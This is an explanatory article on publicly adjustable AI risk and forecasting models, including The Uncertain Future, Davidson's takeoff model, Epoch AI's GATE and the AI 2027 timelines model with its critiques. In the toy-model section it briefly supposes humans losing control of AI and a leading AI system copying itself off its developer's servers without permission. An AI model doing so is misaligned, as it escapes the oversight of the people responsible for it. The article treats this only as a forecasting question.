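# Public AI risk models that let critics enter their own assumptions

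## What is an adjustable public model of AI risk, and why publish one?

An adjustable public model of AI risk is a published calculation about the future of AI that any reader can rerun with different inputs. The result may be the probability of a catastrophe, a rate of economic growth, or a date, such as the year when AI can do most research without people. Researchers have put such models online since at least 2009 as web pages with sliders, spreadsheets that readers can copy, and lists of questions that several people answer side by side.

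People who argue about AI risk often share very little common ground. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Exchanging these totals may do little to resolve the disagreement. Adjustable models are meant to help the two sides find the assumption that produces the gap and then look for evidence on it, though each side might set the sliders to give the total it started with.

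### A toy model

Suppose a modeller publishes three numbers:

- 0.6, the probability that by 2060 someone builds AI that outperforms people at nearly all work
- 0.2, the probability that people lose control of that AI, if someone builds it
- 0.5, the probability that an existential catastrophe follows, if people lose control

The three numbers multiply to 6%. They are the model's *parameters*, the values it takes as given, and also its *defaults*, the values a visitor sees before changing anything. The 0.2 and the 0.5 are *conditional probabilities*, meaning each is the chance of one event assuming another has happened. A reader who thinks such AI will never arrive still has to estimate how likely a loss of control would be if it did.

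The model's *structure* is the multiplication of the three numbers, which users usually cannot change. Some readers may think a catastrophe could happen while humans fully control AI, for example if a government orders an obedient AI to design a pathogen. They can't express that view by entering their real estimates of the three numbers. They can raise one number above their estimate, which may give a total they agree with but misrepresents their reasons for it.

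Few people are sure that a value is exactly 0.2, so modellers often replace single values with ranges. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer runs the model thousands of times, drawing each parameter at random from a stated distribution. Suppose the first number varies between 0.4 and 0.8, the second between 0 and 0.4, and the third between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value in a range equally likely. The average result is still 6%, but a single run can give anything from zero to about 22%.

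A *sensitivity analysis* measures how much the result moves when each parameter changes. Here, each parameter moves across its range while the other two stay at their defaults. Changing the chance that someone builds the AI moves the result from 4% to 8%, while changing the chance of losing control moves it from zero to 12%. Because the result is more sensitive to the chance of losing control, that is a good place to start for anyone who disputes the total.

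If a worried reader enters 0.3 for loss of control, a sceptic enters 0.02, and both keep the other defaults, their results are 9% and 0.6%, and the whole gap comes from that one input. That is progress, but the input is not yet a *crux*, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question, because "How likely is loss of control?" only restates the disagreement. A better candidate would be whether, by 2030, testers catch a leading AI system copying itself off its developer's servers without permission. If a yes would move the sceptic from 0.02 to 0.2, the question is a crux for the sceptic, at least in principle. Forecasting researchers also weight the change by how likely each answer is, so a sceptic who gives a yes one chance in a thousand will probably learn little from waiting for the answer.

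### Playgrounds, editable estimates and shared chains

A *playground* is a web page where visitors set a model's inputs with sliders or input boxes and see a chart redraw. It suits calculations that nobody could do by hand, such as a simulation of AI research speeding itself up over several years. However, visitors may never look at the model's equations and mostly cannot change them.

An *editable estimate* is a model that critics can copy and change, and they can rewrite its formulas as easily as its numbers if they can follow the formulas. Its author builds it in a tool such as Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for probability distributions, or Squiggle, a programming language for working with them. Longterm Wiki lists both as projects of a nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen founded in 2019.

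A *shared chain of conditional probabilities* is the toy model with more steps. Someone splits a large claim into steps, and people who disagree separately estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. This needs only a table, which shows different people's answers side by side, whereas a visitor to a playground normally sees only one set of results. But the chain's structure is as fixed as a playground's, so a person who would have split the claim differently still has to use someone else's steps.

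### An early example: The Uncertain Future

The idea is older than the current wave of AI. The code notes for the website *Uncertain Future* list seven developers, who did most of the work in the summer of 2008. They worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the site appeared around October 2009, and the institute announced a beta version on 12 December.

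The Uncertain Future's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, lists in order the four groups of questions that visitors worked through: Is human-level AI possible in principle? How long would it take if nothing unusual happened? What if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupted the research? What if "brain-boosting" methods sped it up? These groups contained more specific inputs, including how long Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) would hold and how much computation a model of the brain would need.

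Visitors used a point-and-click tool to draw a probability distribution for each input, setting a best guess and a degree of uncertainty around it. Most questions used a log-normal distribution, which is skewed and suits quantities a person might misjudge by a factor of ten or a hundred. Experts' published opinions appeared beside the input box, so that someone who knew nothing about nuclear risk could adopt one.

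The model ran on a continuous-time Bayes net, a set of linked variables, each of which can change at any moment at a rate that depends on the state of the others. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) explains that the developers fixed the links and let the user set the parameters. Each simulated history ended with human-level AI, a catastrophe, or the year 2070, whichever came first. The user then saw how likely each kind of future was, given those parameters.

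The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that people who start from the defaults will probably adjust too little, because a number seen recently pulls the next guess toward it. It also acknowledged that the model treated a user's uncertainty about each input as independent of the rest, although one discovery can shift several inputs together. If it turned out that a working copy of a brain must include every neuron, the estimates for computer hardware and for brain scanning would both go up. Independent draws therefore give too little weight both to very early AI and to long stagnation. The toy simulation above has the same fault. The model's structure also contained assumptions, such as that enhancing human intelligence would speed up AI research. A visitor who expected the opposite disagreed with the equations, not just the default inputs.

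One of the tool's original aims was to help people resolve disagreements. Rayhawk and colleagues imagined two people, Bob and Jane, who disagree about AI and use the tool to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. The paper describes no real pair who tried it.

On 4 February 2011 the institute released the code under the GPL, a free-software licence. The announcement, *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011), called the tool the first web application of its kind. The questionnaire was a Java applet, a small program that ran inside the browser. The major browsers have since dropped applets, so the questionnaire no longer runs in an ordinary browser. A later front page, MIRI's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, which carries the name the institute adopted in 2013, still tells visitors to install Java 6.

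### The case for publishing

The reasons for building such tools have changed little since then. *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces an interactive model from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The team says that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses", which readers can change if they disagree. It publishes these guesses because it would be making them anyway. A forecaster who names a year has already weighed dozens of considerations, and a model lets other people see how. The team adds that modelling helped it work out which arguments deserve the most attention.

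Written-down inputs also let later readers check a forecast before its date arrives, which they couldn't do with the date alone. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model of how AI might accelerate its own development. According to the AI Futures Project, the model with his settings put human-level AI at about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than those settings assumed, and the same model with updated inputs points to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts how John Crox checked Davidson's model in 2025 against real figures for the preceding five years.

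Checking inputs catches only one sort of error, though. When the AI Futures Project revised its own forecast by several years, more of the change came from reworked equations than from new data. Adjusting sliders would not have exposed the need to rework the equations. Critics have to read the model's structure for that, which they can do if it is published.

Another reason to publish an adjustable model is that it may help people discuss their disagreements. The developers of The Uncertain Future thought that people who can only restate their overall impressions make no progress, while people who break the question into pieces can find a specific difference and discuss it. This is the most ambitious claim made for these models and the least supported in the founding documents, which argue for it but don't test it.

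### The case against

The economist Robert Pindyck made the opposing argument about climate policy, where models with contestable inputs have a longer history. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) attacked the large models that economists use to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from one more ton of carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus had estimated $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern's results implied more than $200. They used different models, but most of the gap came from the discount rate, the rate at which harm counts for less the further off it is. The choice of rate largely determines the answer. Pindyck argued that modellers with that much freedom can get almost any result they want and pass off an opinion as science. A public model with adjustable assumptions gives every user the same freedom.

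Pindyck also did not think that Monte Carlo simulation helps. He took three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and found that they gave very different answers about how much people should pay to prevent it. In the toy model, the range from 0 to 0.4 for loss of control is invented. Running the model ten thousand times produces a smooth curve that looks impressive but adds no information about AI beyond what was in that range.

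Pindyck's main example can also be read in the models' favour. Climate models made it possible to trace the disagreement between Nordhaus and Stern to one input, the discount rate, and this is the kind of diagnosis Rayhawk and colleagues wanted for Bob and Jane. It did not settle the disagreement, because economists differ over the right discount rate partly on ethical grounds, which climate data cannot resolve. Pindyck proposed asking experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophic falls in output and using them in a calculation that anyone can follow. He conceded that this is also a model. It looks much like a short chain of probabilities, so his complaint about false rigour applies most strongly to large playgrounds with many hidden equations.

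For AI, the objection goes further. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters of human extinction have no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so they are left with guesses, which people take more seriously when they are expressed as numbers. They accept such forecasting as an academic activity but object to its use in public policy. They also argue that hardly any evidence exists that could change a forecaster's estimate, and they cite a months-long tournament in which few participants changed their minds. If they are right, an adjustable model of extinction risk can show where people disagree but can't help them resolve the disagreement.

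How far that holds probably depends on the input. The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* offers asteroids as a contrasting case, because observers can gather data without waiting for a disaster, and enough data confines the model's key parameter to a narrow range whatever anyone believed beforehand. Some inputs to AI models are similar, such as the growth of computing power, which can be measured every year. But the chance that a loss of control ends in catastrophe can't be measured this way, so two people could watch the same decade of AI progress and keep their different estimates of it. Adjustable models will therefore probably be better at settling disagreements about timing than about the chance of catastrophe.

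A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn gives the example of a die with three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, depending on the hidden faces, and a reasonable guess is 1/3. Similarly, one expert may put the chance of catastrophe at 25% because of solid evidence for and against it, while another knows almost nothing and leans slightly toward safety. Both would enter the same number. A strong new finding should change the second expert's estimate much more than the first's, but the number doesn't show which expert is which. Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

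### What would count as success

An adjustable model succeeds at handling disagreement if people use it to identify the input they disagree on, agree on what evidence bears on that input, and change their number when the evidence arrives. The climate economists identified the input but did not complete the other two steps.

A visitor's final answers don't show whether they learned something from the model or only confirmed what they already believed. Suppose a visitor expects a total of 5% but gets 30%. The Uncertain Future's developers considered such a mismatch useful because either the gut feeling or one of the inputs must be wrong, and the visitor can look for the mistake. But the visitor can also adjust the inputs until the total is 5%. Both routes may end at identical settings, so telling them apart requires a record of what people believed beforehand, what they changed, and why.

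In a reply to a reader, an AI Futures Project forecaster wrote that team members prefer different settings for various parameters. The forecaster was also eager for real-world data on how much AI already speeds up AI research, to compare with the model's figure. The forecaster thus publicly named an input and the evidence that bears on it ahead of time, but did not say in the reply how far off the figure would have to be before anyone changed a setting.

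## How do the playgrounds for AI takeoff and economic growth work?

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model also centers on how much AI speeds up AI research. Davidson developed it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Davidson wanted to estimate how long takeoff would last, counting from a slightly earlier point, when AI can do 20% of the mental work in the economy.

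Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built a playground for the model. In March 2025 it released another for its own model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which calculates how the same kind of AI progress would affect investment and economic growth.

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson's calculation starts from two numbers. The first is the computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out) with 2020 algorithms. That estimate is based on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and evolution as rough guides to how much computation intelligence requires. The second number is how many times more computation this training takes than training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was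 10,000.

To calculate percentages of tasks, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full text, weights each task by the total pay that people earned for doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber deciding what to do next. AI can "readily" do a task if adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take a determined organisation less than a year. Davidson concedes that nobody can straightforwardly measure most of these quantities today. Two users who enter different gaps may therefore struggle to find data that favours either of them.

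The length of takeoff depends on how fast developers cross the gap. Davidson measures their progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. For the largest training run, a summary on the site of Coefficient Giving breaks it into three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Halving the computation that software needs to do a job raises effective compute as much as doubling the budget. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years. Davidson expected it to grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold, so crossing that gap would take between two and just under six years.

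Growth would probably speed up along the way. As AI takes over research tasks, software and chips improve faster, which lets developers train AI that takes over more research tasks. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of AI research tasks would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3, rising to about 1.8 at 40%. In the simulations, this feedback cut the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. Astral Codex Ten gives the overall prediction as about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

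Some inputs have effects that a visitor may not expect. Shrinking the gap while keeping the requirement for full automation fixed shortens takeoff, but it also delays full automation, because AI does little to help research until shortly before that point. People who expect a sudden takeoff often expect it soon, but in this model a smaller gap makes takeoff later unless they also lower the requirement.

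AI's share of tasks is also a poor guide to its effect on the economy. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology are held fixed, because it can't replace physical inputs, such as those needed to build a house.

### The takeoff website

The website has a page where users can enter parameter values and see graphs of the main variables and tables of results. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes four reports that the site also offers. One summarises a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 samples of the parameter values, and another repeats the simulation with a more aggressive distribution for the computation that full automation requires. A third compares scenarios side by side, and the last covers parameter importance, using what Epoch AI calls a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. The *Description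 of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the equations and traces them to Cotra's framework and to economists' earlier models of automation.

The aggressive simulation matters because the forecast depends heavily on the compute requirement. Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three. With a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, those chances would rise to 40% and 70%. A critic who thinks that brains are a bad guide to AI can see from this roughly how much the objection would change the forecast.

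The 10,000 samples are less useful to such a critic, because Pindyck's complaint about Monte Carlo runs of climate models applies to them almost unchanged.

### GATE's loop

GATE includes more economics. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which society's investment in AI yields effective compute, AI does more tasks, output rises, and society has more to invest. The model's documentation lists 35 parameters.

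A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, makes all the investment decisions. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner looks ahead and picks the division that gives the average household the most satisfaction over time, giving less weight to the future than to the present.

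Chips and research together produce the effective compute. Chips cost more the faster the planner adds them, and 30% of the stock wears out each year. Research follows an equation that economists use for innovation in general. For software it is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is the efficiency of the software and R is yearly spending on software research. The constant θ is set so that growth starts at 70% a year. The exponent λ controls how much extra spending raises growth. At its default of 0.14, doubling the spending raises the growth rate by only about 10%, from 70% to 77%. The exponent φ sets how much harder ideas get to find. At the default settings, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7%.

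The ratio λ/φ, which Epoch AI calls the returns to research, determines long-run progress. If spending doubles every time efficiency does, progress keeps accelerating when the ratio is above 1, because the extra money outweighs the harder problems, and slows down when it is below 1. The default is 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, but the estimates that Epoch AI cites for various kinds of software range from 0.5 to 3, so two people could each enter a published figure and get opposite results. This ratio is one of the best candidates for a crux among GATE's inputs, since researchers can estimate it from past spending and progress.

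Acceleration can't last forever in either case, because GATE also sets a ceiling on efficiency. Growth shrinks steadily as the logarithm of S approaches the logarithm of the ceiling. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025, so when it is 100 times as efficient, growth is half what the equation above would give. Epoch AI considers ceilings anywhere from 100 to a trillion times the 2025 level plausible.

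The planner next splits the effective compute between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running it determines how many "digital workers" do them. Using more compute to run AI can substitute for training, up to a point. With the default settings, using 100,000 times as much compute on a task has the effect of a training run about 300 times larger.

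The share of tasks that AI can do starts at about 10% and stays there until training runs reach a threshold of effective compute. Each tenfold increase beyond that adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task. Full automation takes about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP by default, and the threshold is nearly six orders of magnitude lower, so each tenfold increase adds about 15 points.

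GATE then combines the work on all tasks into one quantity, effective labour:

T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the work that people and AI together do on task i, and the integral adds up all tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. The substitution parameter ρ measures how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. GATE allows only negative values of ρ, so plenty of one kind never makes up for a shortage of another very well, and the tasks in shortest supply hold back the rest.

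Output depends on effective labour T, capital K and a factor F that nobody can produce more of, such as land:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

A is *total factor productivity*, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour, capital and land. The exponents α and μ set how strongly output depends on capital and land. The planner divides the new output as before, and the loop repeats.

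*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's post announcing the model, says that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year while AI is taking over tasks. At the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and recommends using the results only as a qualitative description. The planner spends this much mainly because it knows from the start that full automation is coming and what it will be worth.

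### Objections as switches

Economists have reasons to doubt growth on this scale, and GATE lets users include some of them in the model. One concerns displaced workers. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks. Users can choose the opposite extreme, in which no one can change tasks.

The effect is easy to work out by hand. Take an economy with no AI in which workers are spread evenly over all tasks, and call the amount of work on each task 1, so that effective labour is also 1. Let ρ be −1. The formula then becomes:

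T = 1 / (∫₀¹ (1/Tᵢ) di)

This is the formula for average speed on a journey with legs of equal length, where Tᵢ is the speed on leg i. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them, 1/Tᵢ is zero for those tasks, just as a leg travelled at infinite speed takes no time. The result then depends only on the remaining 10% of tasks.

If workers can't move between tasks, the work on each remaining task is still 1. The integral is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so effective labour is 1/0.1 = 10 times its starting level. If they can move, the whole workforce moves to the remaining tenth of the tasks, and each task gets 10 times as much work. The integral is then 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01, so effective labour is 100 times its starting level. While people still have to do that last tenth, more AI can't raise effective labour above 10 times its starting level in the first case or 100 times in the second.

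For any share f of tasks that AI can do, the caps are (1−f)^(1/ρ) if workers stay put and (1−f)^(1/ρ − 1) if they move. The first formula gives the 2.25-fold increase in Epoch AI's own example, which has unlimited labour on a third of the tasks and a ρ of −0.5. Epoch AI's default for ρ is −0.65, and it considers values from −5 to −0.2. With 90% of tasks automated, the caps vary enormously over that range:

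| Substitution parameter ρ | Cap if workers cannot move | Cap if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| −0.65 (default) | about 35 | about 350 |
| −1 | 10 | 100 |
| −5 | about 1.6 | about 16 |

The switch changes the cap by a factor of 10, while ρ changes it by a factor of more than 60,000, so disagreements about retraining may matter less than disagreements about ρ. Epoch AI based its default for ρ on economy-wide estimates of substitution. Those estimates come from economies in which people still do most of the work, and they may not hold once AI does 90% of it.

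Output grows less than effective labour if capital stays the same. With ρ at −1, no land term and the default α of 0.35, the 100-fold increase in labour raises output about 20-fold, and the 10-fold increase raises it about 4.5-fold. If capital then grows in line with output, the total increase in output eventually reaches the full 100-fold or 10-fold.

Users can also choose whether land affects output by changing μ. By default, μ is zero and land has no effect, so once AI can do every task, the economy can grow by building more chips and machines until computing nears a cap that GATE sets because chips give off heat. If a user sets μ to 0.1, doubling both labour and capital multiplies output by about 1.87 instead of 2, so each round of investment adds a little less growth than the last.

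The model represents research spillovers with a "wedge". A company that pays for research gets only part of the benefit, because competitors copy the results, so companies do less research than a planner would. The wedge divides research spending by a number that the user picks. With λ at 0.14, dividing by 5 lowers the growth that a given budget produces by about 20%. Epoch AI admits that this overcorrects, because the wedge also reduces society's gain from research, while real spillovers reduce only what the investor earns.

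Users can also make investors doubt that AI will ever do everything. In the documentation's example, investors begin with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80% and a 20% chance that it never stops. When AI passes the halfway mark, they drop the first possibility and spread its probability over the others. (The example ends up with 55% and 45%, while the formula in *GATE* gives 60% and 40%.)

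These doubts affect only investment. Automation reaches the highest limit on the user's list, whatever investors believe. A sceptic who gives full automation a 20% chance will still see it happen, only later. To see a future without it, the sceptic has to give it a 0% chance, which is a stronger claim than most sceptics make.

### What no setting changes

Users can't remove the planner from GATE. The model has no competing AI companies, so users can't test what happens if companies race each other or hold back a product. It also has no prices, wages or interest rates, which makes it harder to check, because market prices reflect expectations about the future. If investors expected growth of 20% a year, interest rates might reflect that long before output did. *GATE* proposes adding such prices in future work, partly so that researchers can test the model sooner.

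Epoch AI's model holds total factor productivity constant, so AI can improve chips and software but never discovers a drug or a cheaper way to build a bridge. Economists discuss AI's effect on research in general more than most other mechanisms, but Epoch AI left it out because it often makes growth unlimited in the equations, and the planner's calculation breaks down if future consumption is infinite. The omission probably makes the growth figures too low. Even AI research takes only money as its input, so AI can speed it up only by increasing what society has to spend, whereas in Davidson's model AI does research tasks itself.

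GATE's list of tasks is fixed too. Some economists expect new jobs to appear as old ones go, as they have in the past, and think this will prevent full automation. A user can approximate that view only by capping the share of tasks that AI can do. GATE also doesn't distinguish physical from mental work, so in the model, AI with enough compute can fix a roof without a robot.

GATE can't represent a catastrophe, so a user who expects a boom followed by a catastrophe can enter only the boom. It reports output, consumption, investment, compute, efficiency and the share of tasks that AI does, and its population grows by 0.25% a year no matter what the AI is like. A user can cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation and see how much the cap reduces growth. The model leaves out any disaster the cap might have prevented, so the regulation appears to do only harm. Other models do include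 a tradeoff between growth and extinction.

In Epoch AI's model, AI also never gets better than people at any task that counts. Once AI can do every human task, the model's planner stops spending on training, and Epoch AI warns that predictions near and after that point are probably poor. Davidson's report argues that a fast takeoff would be dangerous, partly because it would leave less time for warning signs and safety research. Readers can't use the sliders to test these arguments.

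The economists Ben Golub, Chad Jones, Tyler Cowen and Anton Korinek gave feedback on GATE before its release, and Golub reviewed it at length. Epoch AI thanked them but did not publish their comments, so outsiders can't tell which of GATE's switches and admitted limitations came from their feedback.

Anyone who wants to criticise GATE by pushing its inputs to extremes has a further problem. The computer finds the planner's best choices by trial and improvement, and for some settings it fails to find them. A version of the documentation that Epoch AI still had online in early November 2026 tells playground users to be suspicious of odd results and to move the inputs slightly to see whether the results jump. An absurd output may mean that an assumption is absurd, or only that the solver got stuck. (By the end of the month, the main documentation page no longer mentioned a playground.)

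### How defaults age

Two changes of different kinds explain most of why the Full Takeoff Model's date for full automation moved from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The model's original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's later figures for hardware and algorithms imply about twelvefold. Changing only this input moves the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

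The other change was a new judgement about the requirement. It assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, then uses Davidson's estimate of how much more compute each further share of tasks needs. This gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below the original. This change alone moves the date to 2032, and both together move it to late 2028. But the 2.5% is a guess from a plausible range of 1% to 10%, so a sceptic could accept every new measurement and still put the date at 2034.

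GATE has begun to go out of date in the same way. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's documentation still started the simulation at the beginning of 2025, with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, and yearly investment in AI chips of $200 billion, based on 2024 spending. Some of the figures were already old when GATE came out. Epoch AI estimated spending on software research at $5 billion a year by guessing, from the number of people who published machine learning papers in 2019, that there were now 50,000 researchers, and assuming each was paid $100,000.

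A careful user can look up current values for most of these, but those probably aren't the ones that matter most. In Epoch AI's experience, the results depend most on the returns to hardware and software research, the compute that full automation requires, and how far below that requirement AI starts taking over tasks. Epoch AI considers anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP possible for the full automation requirement, a hundred-million-fold range.

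The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median parameters put full automation in 2034. GATE's default estimate of the compute required still comes from Cotra's 2020 report. Replacing that report's estimate did the most to bring Davidson's date forward. The AI Futures Project has since dropped the comparison with the brain in its own model and sets the requirement by extrapolating from AI's performance on coding tasks.

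## What happened when critics changed the numbers in the AI 2027 timelines model?

The AI Futures Project published its first forecast based on coding tasks in April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the story's website within a few weeks. The team explained in a supplement why it found the date plausible and released the roughly 300 lines of code behind it. The code had no sliders, but a few readers who could run it changed its numbers.

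The supplement forecasts the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the AI 2027 story, this happens in March 2027. Two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, entered their own parameters into two models. With Lifland's parameters, the median arrival date was August 2027 in the simpler model and December 2028 in the more complicated one. Critics concentrated on the simpler model.

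### The time-horizon method

The simpler model extends a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and recorded which ones AI systems completed. A system's 80% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The forecast started from the 15-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

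Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland 10 years. The code calculated how long AI would take to reach that threshold and added time for it to become fast and cheap enough. It then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way. The calculation was run as a Monte Carlo simulation, with most parameters drawn from log-normal distributions.

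The result depends mostly on how quickly the horizon doubles. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and closer to four months since 2024. The forecasters started from 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40% probability to an "exponential" case, in which the doubling time stays the same, and 40% to 45% to a "superexponential" case, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

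The supplement described the superexponential case in words and gave no equation, so titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived one. (The name is the pseudonym of a computational physicist.) Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks α. The first doubling takes T₀, the second takes T₀(1−α), the third takes T₀(1−α)², and so on. Adding up n of them gives the total time t:

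t = T₀ × (1 − (1−α)ⁿ) / α

After n doublings, the starting horizon H₀ has grown to H₀ × 2ⁿ. Solving the first equation for n and substituting it gives the horizon at time t:

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1−α))

With the April values, and t in months, that is:

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The horizon reaches 24 hours of work after 22.5 months, about five work-years of 2,000 hours each after 36 months, and about 470 work-years after 40.5 months. At 45 months the bracket equals zero and the horizon is infinite. When titotal entered a date in 2030, which is past that point, the result was a complex number.

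As titotal acknowledged, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation before then, and the code stops using this one once the horizon reaches the threshold. The bigger problem is that the breakdown date, T₀/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and ran the full simulation again. titotal reports that the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035, even though an AI that far behind should need decades more to catch up.

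The formula shows why. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 extra doublings. In the exponential case, these add more than 13 years. In the superexponential case, AI reaches a 10-year horizon after about 37 months if it starts at 15 minutes and after about 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds. A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the result by eight months, before any speedup of research. The AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds takes 44 months to reach 15 minutes and then less than four weeks to reach 10 years.

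The peak in 2026 therefore probably comes from the superexponential runs. Some of them had a first doubling time as short as 2.5 months, which makes the horizon infinite after 25 months, and research speedups shorten that further. The new input did change the other runs, which moved the median back to 2035.

Nobody believes that AI started at 15 nanoseconds, but the model is also insensitive to inputs that people do disagree about. A sceptic might think Lifland's 10-year threshold is far too easy and raise it to 1,000 years. That delays reaching the threshold by two and a half years in the exponential case and by four months in the superexponential case. By contrast, lowering α from 10% to 5% moves the arrival of the 10-year horizon from 37 months to 51, and raising it to 15% moves it to 28. The original simulation made thousands of random draws but kept α, one of the inputs that mattered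 most, at exactly 10% in every run.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered the nanosecond test in the project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025). They think the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the calendar date. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, so that the doubling time has fallen to 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. On a graph, this shifts the whole curve to the right.

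Applying their rule to the Reddit user's number gives a first doubling that takes about 16 years:

| Assumption | Time to a 10-year horizon from 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 6.1 years | 19.5 years |
| Superexponential, only the starting horizon changed | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Superexponential, first doubling time changed to match | 3.1 years | about 162 years |

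The correction works, and it doesn't change the forecast that starts from a 15-minute horizon. It also means that the starting horizon and the first doubling time depend on each other, though the code treated them as separate inputs. Lifland had conceded much the same in an earlier exchange on the forum LessWrong, where he said the team was more or less hard-coding the superexponential parameters to the current horizon. The Uncertain Future had a similar fault because it drew related inputs independently. A user who changes one number at a time in such a model gets a misleading answer with no warning on the screen.

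### What else titotal found

Most of titotal's critique concerns the model's structure. The main objection is that the model gave the superexponential curve 40% of the probability with very little justification. For example, the supplement argued that AI companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and that this was evidence for accelerating growth. But shorter delays make progress look faster from outside than it is inside the companies. Lifland agreed and removed the argument.

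The supplement also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That might be true of people, but titotal was doubtful, and more doubtful about AI, because it learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks. The remaining evidence was the recent speedup in METR's data, which METR had warned might be a one-time gain.

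Running a forecasting model backwards is another way to test it. The code contained a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, starting at 1.1 in 2025 and rising to 8.5 (Lifland's median) when superhuman coders arrive. When run backwards, the model implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic guessed in the same supplement that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Further back, the multiplier fell below 1, which implies that AI tools slowed researchers down in 2022, when they barely had such tools.

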